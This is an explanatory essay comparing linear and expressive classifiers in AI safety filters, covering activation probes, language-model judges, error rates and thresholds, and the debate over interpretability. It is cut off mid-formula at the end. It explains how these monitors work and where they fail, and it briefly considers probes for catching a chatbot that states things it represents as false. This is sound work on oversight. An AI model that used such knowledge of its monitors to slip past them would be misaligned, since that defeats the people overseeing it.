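# Linear and Expressive Classifiers in AI Safety Filters: What Is Lost in Interpretability

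## Safety filters and the two kinds of classifier

A safety filter is a classifier whose output determines whether a piece of text is allowed, blocked or sent to a reviewer, in order to prevent harm. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here usually "harmful" and "harmless". Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run many of these filters and build them in very different ways. A linear classifier gives each feature of the text one fixed number, its coefficient, which anyone can look up. An expressive classifier, such as a neural network, can respond to combinations of features and often makes fewer errors, but it has no comparable list of numbers to read. People disagree about how serious a loss this is when an expressive filter replaces a linear one.

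### Where filters act

The earliest place to apply a filter is the text on which a model trains. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep knowledge about biological threats out of a model by filtering this text. A keyword list screens every document, and any document with two or more of the listed terms goes to ModernBERT, a small neural network for reading text, which makes the final decision on whether to keep it. Because nearly 92% of the documents in the main training set never reached ModernBERT, running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies the idea to single tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text. The paper acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge useful for both research and attacks, but it favors filtering at this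 stage because safeguards added after training are not yet robust.

Other filters act on users' requests. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. If a request triggers one, a less capable model may answer it.

Output filters run while the model is writing or just after. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a separate check, and then either resumes the answer or ends it. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers on its training data, so it has filters in all three places.

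The harm from a mistake depends on where the filter is used. Probably nobody notices if it wrongly removes a training document, but if it wrongly blocks a request, a person goes without an answer.

### The linear classifier

Logistic regression is the usual kind of linear classifier. Before it can do anything, someone has to turn the text into numbers, and the simplest way is to have one feature for each word in a vocabulary: 1 if the word occurs in the text, 0 if it does not. The classifier then computes

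score = b + w·x = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the features, the w's are the coefficients, and b, the bias, is the score of a text in which no feature is present. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 1. Training adjusts b and the coefficients until the probabilities fit a set of examples that people or other models have labelled. After training, these values stay fixed.

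Suppose training produced a bias of −2.5 and a few coefficients (all invented for this example), and two users each send a four-word request.

| | "write undetectable ransomware today" | "remove undetectable ransomware today" |
|---|---|---|
| bias | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| write | +0.4 | 0 |
| remove | 0 | −1.2 |
| undetectable | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| ransomware | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| today | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| score | 1.8 | 0.2 |
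| probability of harm | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Each entry is a word's contribution to the score, its coefficient times its feature value, and the contributions add up to the whole score. "Ransomware" contributes the most, adding 2.3, which multiplies the odds of harm by about ten. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5, it also blocks the second request, which looks like a plea from a victim, because "remove" subtracts only 1.2 while "undetectable" and "ransomware" together add 4.0. To fix this, an engineer can see which coefficient to change and can work out in advance how the change will affect every other request that contains the word. This makes linear classifiers attractive, though it is harder to tell how far a coefficient can be trusted to describe the effect of its own word.

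### What a linear score cannot express

In a linear classifier that scores individual words, no word can change what another contributes to the total score. "Undetectable" adds 1.7 whether it appears beside "ransomware" or in a question about sewing an undetectable hem. This often matters little, because harmful texts tend to contain several suspicious words, but in some cases it makes correct classification impossible.

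Take requests that consist of a verb, "enable" or "disable", and a noun, "alarm" or "malware". Let x₁ = 1 for "disable" and x₂ = 1 for "malware", with 0 for the alternatives. Disabling an alarm and enabling malware are harmful. Enabling an alarm and disabling malware are harmless. Now add up the scores in each group:

- harmful: (b + w₁) + (b + w₂) = 2b + w₁ + w₂
- harmless: b + (b + w₁ + w₂) = 2b + w₁ + w₂

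The two sums are equal whatever the coefficients are. A filter that got all four requests right would need both harmful scores above its threshold and both harmless scores at or below it, which would make the first sum larger than the second. So no linear score on these two features can do the job, however much data the engineer collects. (On paper, the four requests are the corners of a square with the harmful ones diagonally opposite, and no straight line has both of them on one side and both harmless ones on the other.)

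One extra term is enough to solve the problem:

score = x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ − 0.5

This gives +0.5 for the two harmful requests and −0.5 for the two harmless ones. The −2 applies only when "disable" and "malware" occur together, and statisticians call such a term an interaction. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds safety classifiers in the same way. It starts with a linear score and adds products of two features, then three, and so on up to five.

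### Two sources of power

An engineer can compute the product x₁·x₂ beforehand and supply it as a third feature, x₃. The score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5 is then linear in the three features, with three coefficients that anyone can look up, and it classifies all four requests correctly. But the list of coefficients can become very long, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. A filter's power depends on both its features and its classifier, and an engineer can move complexity from one to the other.

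Features can also limit an expressive classifier. "Disable the alarm but not the malware" and "disable the malware but not the alarm" contain the same words. A filter that receives only word counts must give them the same score, even if its classifier is a large neural network, because the counts omit word order, the only difference between them.

Most current work therefore uses richer features. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Activations, which are richer still, are the numbers a language model computes as it passes each token through dozens of layers. Each layer produces thousands of numbers per token, and these depend on the words that came before. By the middle layers, the activations may well encode what the user wants to disable.

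A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and the simplest kind is linear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against misuse, gives the formula for a linear probe. It is the logistic regression from the ransomware example, with activations in place of words. The probe computes a probability at each token, so it can monitor an answer as the model writes it. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model would need about 8 billion.

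That probe has 188,416 coefficients. Each is a fixed number in a linear formula, and each contribution is as exact as the 2.3 for "ransomware" was. But the feature each coefficient multiplies is an activation computed by a very expressive network, and it has no name, only a layer and a position. The filter is linear in form, but whether it is still readable is a separate question, and much of the dispute about linear and expressive filters depends on distinguishing the two.

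One way to get names back is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate neural network that learns a large set of directions, called SAE features. There are often many more features than activations, and the SAE is trained to rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and, if those texts have something in common, give it a label such as "infectious diseases". A linear classifier on SAE features then has labelled coefficients again, and Oldfield and colleagues cite earlier work that built probes in this way. But the labels are summaries that somebody wrote after looking at examples, so the meaning of an SAE feature is less certain than that of a word feature such as "ransomware".

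### More expressive probes, and language models as judges

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the simplest neural network. An MLP probe multiplies the activations by a table of coefficients, replaces every negative result with zero, and repeats this once or more before adding up a final score. Without the zeroing step, the successive tables would reduce to a single linear formula. The enable/disable problem needs only two intermediate numbers. Let h₁ be x₁ + x₂, and let h₂ be x₁ + x₂ − 1 with negatives set to zero. Then h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 has the right sign in all four cases. Training can find an equivalent to the product of the two features, so nobody has to supply it. But h₂ has no obvious name, and a real MLP probe can have hundreds of quantities like it.

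An attention probe deals with a different weakness. A request has one set of activations for each token, and a basic linear probe averages over them all. Suppose that 10 tokens in a request of 1,000 score +5 each and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, and the harmful passage slips through. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a report from Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, define the attention probe as a weighted average instead:

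score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

Here yⱼ is the activations at token j after they pass through a small MLP. The list v scores each token for harm, and the list q determines how much the token counts. If q·y is 6 for the ten harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token weighs about 400 times as much as a harmless one, and the score rises to 3.8. A full attention probe adds up several such averages, each with its own v and q. The weights change with every text, so a token no longer has a fixed contribution that someone could look up in advance.

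The most expressive option is a second language model that reads the text and judges it. Kramár and colleagues place the user's text after a fixed set of instructions and take the verdict from the model's reply. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations in which a great deal could go wrong for someone. They gave the judge two possible continuations of the text, one calling the situation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared how probable the model made each. They also tried retraining judges for the task by replacing the model's last layer with a linear classifier and training the whole model. Even a retrained judge with billions of parameters can therefore end in a linear formula, but that formula doesn't make the judge interpretable.

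McKenzie and colleagues estimate that judges use about a million times as much computation as comparable probes, so developers tend to use the two in sequence. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from a smaller language model. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the other classifier's. The system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Because a refusal depends on both a linear and an expressive classifier, the probe's coefficients explain only part of it. OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 is similar in outline. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a specially trained language model then assigns the response to a category of threat.

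### Errors, thresholds and rare harms

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Recall is the second rate turned round, the share of harmful items that the filter catches. When OpenAI reports recall of 80.6% for its cybersecurity monitoring on a deliberately difficult test set, it means that the system missed about one case in five. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The F1 score combines the last two:

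F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is their harmonic mean, and it stays low if either of them is low.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar choice for cybersecurity: the company deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, a zone it calls the safety margin, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Reducing either missed harm or false alarms without increasing the other requires a better classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build one. The company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it and checked that it still generally triggered on dangerous material. In its tests,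 the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

When harm is rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, would violate its harassment policy. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. In a million turns, it would catch about 77 of the 86 violations and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless turns. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 77 out of 10,077, or about 0.8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 13,000.

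The same filter would have 99% precision and an F1 of 94% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, which is how McKenzie and colleagues balanced theirs. On the live traffic, its F1 would be 1.5%. Published F1 scores are useful for comparing filters on one test set, but they are a poor guide to how a filter will affect users. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and their best judge caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the judges were suitable for use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A much higher false positive rate is tolerable if a flag only sends the text to a second, more careful classifier.

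Some false alarms still reach users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards for its Astra model may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no visible connection to cybersecurity.

### How serious is the loss?

When harms are rare, a filter may mostly stop people who have done nothing wrong. If so, they have some claim to know why it stopped them, and a linear classifier's list of coefficients looks like the natural place to find out. But the rarity of harm also means that a small improvement in the false positive rate spares thousands of people from being wrongly stopped, and an expressive classifier may be the way to get it.

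One view is that the lack of a readable list of coefficients is a serious drawback of expressive filters. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, while the coefficients of a linear filter apply to every text it processes, and a person can inspect them before any harm occurs. Without coefficients to inspect, on this view, developers and the public have to take the filter on trust.

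A second answer is that the loss of interpretability is minor. A filter is meant to stop harmful text and let harmless text through, and people can measure how well it does both without understanding how it works. On this view, choosing a readable filter that makes more mistakes harms users and potential victims for the sake of interpretability.

According to the third answer, the trade-off is misdescribed because linear filters are not always readable, expressive ones are not always unreadable, and readability does not always reduce accuracy. A linear probe with 188,416 unnamed coefficients may be less informative than a list of fifty words, some expressive classifiers can be inspected by other methods, and the gain in accuracy from an expressive classifier may be large for one task and negligible for another.

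## The case for filters that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued against keeping an accurate neural network and attaching a second program to explain its decisions, which is a common alternative to building a readable filter. She wrote about courts, hospitals and lenders, where a model's mistake can, for example, keep someone in prison, but much of her reasoning also applies to safety filters.

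### Why an explanation is not enough

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She defines a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the black box in a form people can understand. If the second model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. So any explanation that is simpler than its black box must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

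Even close agreement between two models' outputs can mislead, because the models may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may never use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model fitted to the scores can use race as a stand-in for them. Similarly, an explanation of a filter's decision might cite the word "ransomware" as the reason for blocking a request when the filter had responded to something else.

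This argument proves that a simpler imitation of a network has errors, but not that it has many. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the network's computations instead of imitating its outputs. Experiments are needed to measure how faithful explanations are in practice.

### Why a readable model may be just as accurate

The case for readable filters depends on whether readable models can be accurate. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the simpler models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences had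 similar error rates.

Her explanation is that a data set often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the developer will tolerate. If R is large, it probably includes many close neighbours of each complicated model. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so some of those neighbours are likely to be simple. For instance, a slightly wavy curve usually has a smoother curve close to it. Finding the simple model can still take a lot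 of computation.

Developers can roughly judge whether a simple, accurate model is worth searching for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, recommends running several kinds of algorithm, from logistic regression to neural networks, on the same data. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set (the models that are about as accurate as the best one) is probably large, and a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist.

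On these grounds, Rudin suggests a rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither rule would force a developer to accept more errors. For filters, the weaker rule would require a company to publish the error rates of a readable filter beside those of its neural network, so the public could see how much accuracy, if any, the company gained by giving up readability.

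### Does text meet her condition?

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy most firmly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where a single pixel, for example, means nothing by itself. Even there she thinks some readability is possible without losing accuracy. Her example is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It is about as accurate as the black boxes it was based on, but it has no short list of coefficients to read. Text is an awkward case because a word has a meaning, but its bearing on harm can depend entirely on its neighbours, as with "disable" and "malware". Activations more clearly fail Rudin's condition that features be meaningful, because they come without names.

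Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes the condition more precise. She calls a problem noisy if cases with the same features can have different outcomes. For example, two defendants may have identical records, but only one is arrested again. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, so complicated models gain little and many models perform equally well. In a problem without noise, the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She puts language processing in this group and says that very complex neural networks dominate there. On her account, there is therefore less reason to expect a readable model to be equally accurate when the data is text.

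Filters probably vary in how noisy their labels are. A request for help getting into a locked phone may come from its owner or from a thief, and the words alone do not show which, so a label for the user's purpose is noisy. A label for whether a document contains instructions for making a nerve agent tends to be less noisy. A developer can find out which case applies by training a logistic regression and a neural network on the same labels and comparing their errors.

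There is another complication for anyone who cites Rudin in defence of linear filters. She thinks linear models are too simple for most problems. Her preferred models include small decision trees and generalized additive models (GAMs), which replace each coefficient with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If a filter's features are 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, a GAM is equivalent to a logistic regression. A GAM can fit a curve to each feature, such as a risk that falls with age and then levels off. But a word feature has only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points. To improve on logistic regression, the filter would need interactions between words.

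### The pneumonia study

The best-known example of people finding a fault by reading a model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On one data set, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

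The project was also testing a less accurate method that produced if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

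The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. It knew several ways to repair them, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network would then recommend sending them home as well. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one coefficient from negative to zero or positive. The team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

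An ordinary test would have missed the fault. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model scored better by predicting that asthmatics would survive. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that such a model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know which patients will die given the usual care. The model becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

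In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used another of the project's data sets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 features per patient, and a death rate of 10.86%. They trained a GAM and a GA2M, which is a GAM with added terms for pairs of features. The GA2M used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a person can view each one as a coloured grid. They compared these models with logistic regression and with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to read. They also ran all five on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

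| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M was the most accurate model on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the other task. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and in its graphs chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death as well. The original project had missed these last two patterns. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained them too.

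This is good evidence that reading a model can expose faults that improve its test scores. It is weaker evidence for using linear classifiers, because the GA2M includes interactions, which makes it an expressive classifier, and logistic regression came last on both tasks. Size also limits how much of a model people can read. The hospital-return model had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers examined only the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. A filter with a coefficient for each of 10,000 words would be even harder to read in full.

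The history also suggests a compromise. The rule-based model exposed the asthma problem even though it was never deployed. Developers of a neural filter could likewise train a readable model on the same data, look for strange patterns, fix the data and then deploy the network. The worry about pregnant women would remain, because the network might have learned a combination of features that the simpler model could not express.

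### The same fault in a safety filter

Suppose a company trains a new filter on its records of past conversations and labels a request harmful if the chatbot answered it with dangerous material. Requests that mention sarin, a nerve agent, almost never led to such an answer, because an older safeguard refused them. The new filter therefore learns to rate requests as safer when they contain the word "sarin". It looks accurate on test conversations from the same records. But when the company retires the old safeguard, the new filter lets through dangerous requests about sarin that the old one would have refused.

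In a linear filter with one feature per word, an engineer reading the list of coefficients would see a negative one next to "sarin" and ask how it got there. A neural network could learn the same pattern without any single number showing it. A tester who tried some requests about sarin with the old safeguard switched off would also find the problem. Reading the coefficients is most valuable for faults that nobody thinks to test for, but we cannot infer from one hospital project how often it would catch them in actual safety classifiers.

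### What a successful probe shows

The engineer could spot the problem with "sarin" because the coefficient had a word beside it. A linear probe on activations has no words beside its coefficients, but some researchers prefer linear probes because a probe's success reveals something about the model it monitors.

If a linear probe reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a single direction in the monitored model's activations already distinguishes them. This suggests that the model itself represents something close to harmfulness. An MLP probe can combine activations nonlinearly, so it may compute the concept itself from simpler information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the text, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.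 In the extreme case, a probe as powerful as a language model could judge requests from activations that did little more than identify the words, so its success would not be evidence that the monitored model represents harmfulness.

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as "adjective" or "plural noun". For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have represented these made-up labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

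| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 intermediate numbers | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 intermediate numbers | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate at part-of-speech tagging. But the large MLP could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself.

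*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because their labels never depend on context, while real labels do. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to a control task is memorization, so selectivity may measure little beyond how easily a probe can memorize words. Later researchers have designed controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting how far along a model was in its reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among examples from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls. A developer of a safety probe could similarly shuffle the labels among requests on the same topic to check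 that the probe detects more than the topic.

### The Othello board

An experiment with the board game Othello shows how an expressive probe can mislead the people who use it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture each other's discs by flipping them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

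Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, while that of MLP probes fell to 1.7%. On a model with random weights, the MLP probes' error rate stayed above 25%, so the low error on the trained model could not have come from the probes alone. When the researchers used an MLP probe to edit the activations, the model chose moves that suited the edited board. They concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

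Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a model trained on Othello games represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The colour that counts as "mine" therefore switches at every move. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

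A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. As in the enable/disable problem, an MLP can detect this combination and a linear score cannot. So the MLP probes had probably computed the colours themselves, from ownership and whose turn it was. The probes were accurate, they did far better on the trained model than on the untrained one, and editing with them worked, but the researchers drew the wrong conclusion about how the model represented the board.

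The linear probes had also misled the researchers. The probes failed only because the researchers had tested for the wrong concept, but the failure suggested that no simple linear representation existed. Still, some information may be nonlinear. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, an MLP with two intermediate layers was the most accurate on a harder task about sentence structure, at 92.8%. Their simplest probe reached 91.0%, and an MLP with one intermediate layer reached 90.5%.

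### When a correct verdict is not enough

A developer may reasonably answer that a filter is meant to stop harmful requests, not to explain the monitored model. Suppose an MLP probe detects "exploit code" and "someone else's server" in the activations and combines them into "cyberattack". The request is for help with a cyberattack, so the filter is right to stop it, whether or not the monitored model also combines the two concepts. People can check the verdict against the text. Nobody expects a separate language model used as a judge to reveal anything about the model it protects, and a probe used for the same purpose need not meet a higher standard.

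I think this answer succeeds for most filters on requests and training data, provided that the verdicts stay correct on unfamiliar text.

A probe that learns its own version of "harmful" from a few thousand examples might make more errors on new kinds of request than one that uses a concept the model learned from vast amounts of text. Researchers can settle this by measuring error rates on unfamiliar data, without a theory of what the probe has found.

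The answer fails when the probe is meant to detect what the model represents as true or false. Suppose a developer wants to catch a chatbot stating things that it represents as false, and trains a probe on true and false statements about subjects the chatbot knows well. In these examples, the false statements are always the ones the chatbot represents as false. An expressive probe could therefore learn to work out whether a statement is actually true, using whatever knowledge the activations contain. It would then flag the chatbot's honest mistakes and miss true statements that the chatbot represented as false. Testing the probe on similar examples would not reveal either problem.

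A linear probe can compute less on its own, so its success is better evidence about the model. That evidence is still far from proof, since even Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71.2% of the arbitrary labels. Nanda and colleagues treated their linear probes as showing only a correlation until they had changed the activations and seen the model's predicted moves change. When they pushed the activations in the direction for "mine" or "yours", the model's predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. The earlier method, which used MLP probes, did nearly as well, with 0.12. An expressive probe can therefore pass a causal test too, but the linear probe also gave the researchers a single direction they could interpret.

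## The case for judging filters by their errors

The pneumonia study made medicine a standard example of why people should be able to read a model, but the best-known argument on the other side also comes from medicine. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood, that they were right to do so when trials showed the treatments worked, and that they should judge diagnostic software by the same standard.

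### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinical trials justify this. If researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo and those on the drug do better, the drug works, even if no one knows how.

London also points out that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. The reasoning was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong.

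In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this position reliabilism and describes it as an argument from consistency, according to which people should hold machine learning models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Someone who prefers a less accurate model because it is readable then owes patients the same justification as someone who prefers a less effective drug. London concluded that, without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit to patients, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote this conclusion in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before disputing it.

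London also draws a different lesson from the asthma pattern. The pneumonia models correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but using them to decide who needed that care was dangerous because the data could not show this. London proposes testing a model on the exact decision it will make and using it only for that decision. The diagnosis is fair, but the pneumonia team discovered the mismatch by reading a rule, and a team with only a neural network would have had to think of it unprompted.

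Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit from what doctors do with a prediction, and that accuracy alone does not ensure doctors will use it well. Doctors may ignore a system they cannot understand. A less accurate system that they do understand could therefore save more lives, and preferring the black box might itself be the lethal prejudice. This argument is stronger for a filter that sends text to a human reviewer, who may decide better after seeing which passage triggered it, than for one that blocks requests automatically, with no person acting on its output.

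### What people want interpretability for

Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a "black box problem". Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it as a means to another goal, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If so, they should name that goal and look for the best way to reach it, which may not involve interpreting the algorithm.

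A developer might worry that a filter discriminates against people who write in a particular dialect by wrongly blocking their requests. A linear filter has no coefficient labelled "dialect", and the bias might come from small coefficients on hundreds of ordinary words. The developer can check for this more directly by collecting harmless requests in several dialects and comparing the false positive rates. This test works equally well for a neural network.

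Similarly, explaining why a filter blocked a request does not justify blocking it. In the invented example of "write undetectable ransomware today", the contributions add up to 1.8, which fully explains why the filter blocked the request. Whether blocking it was right depends on what the user asked for and what the answer would have enabled. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

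Krishnan's argument does not rule out readable filters. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's admission that the paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Reading a list of coefficients may sometimes be the easiest way to reach a goal, but the argument requires defenders of readability to say what that goal is. For most safety filters, the main goal is to prevent harm without refusing legitimate requests, and people can count both kinds of failure.

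### The price of a readable filter

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A linear filter misses 30% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. An expressive filter misses 10% and wrongly blocks 0.5%.

| | Linear filter | Expressive filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | 30 | 10 | 20 |
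| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |

For every million requests, a developer who chooses the linear filter lets through 20 more harmful requests and turns away about 5,000 more people with legitimate ones. The gap between real filters may be much smaller, and if two filters make the same errors, choosing the more readable one adds none.

To add the two kinds of error, someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one missed harm. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their cyberattack detectors, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the false negative rate, because attacks are rare and the researchers almost never wanted to flag ordinary users. They gave the false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks a twenty-fifth of the weight of the rate on ordinary traffic.

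Under the first of these weights, a one-percentage-point rise in false positives is as bad as a ten-point rise in misses. In the illustration, those rises are about 10,000 wrongful refusals and 10 missed harmful requests, so one miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, the linear filter's 20 extra misses and 5,000 extra wrongful refusals add up to 20 × 1,000 + 5,000 = 25,000 units per million requests.

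### When readability pays

A readable filter could still be the better choice if reading it prevented something worse. It pays when

p × D > L

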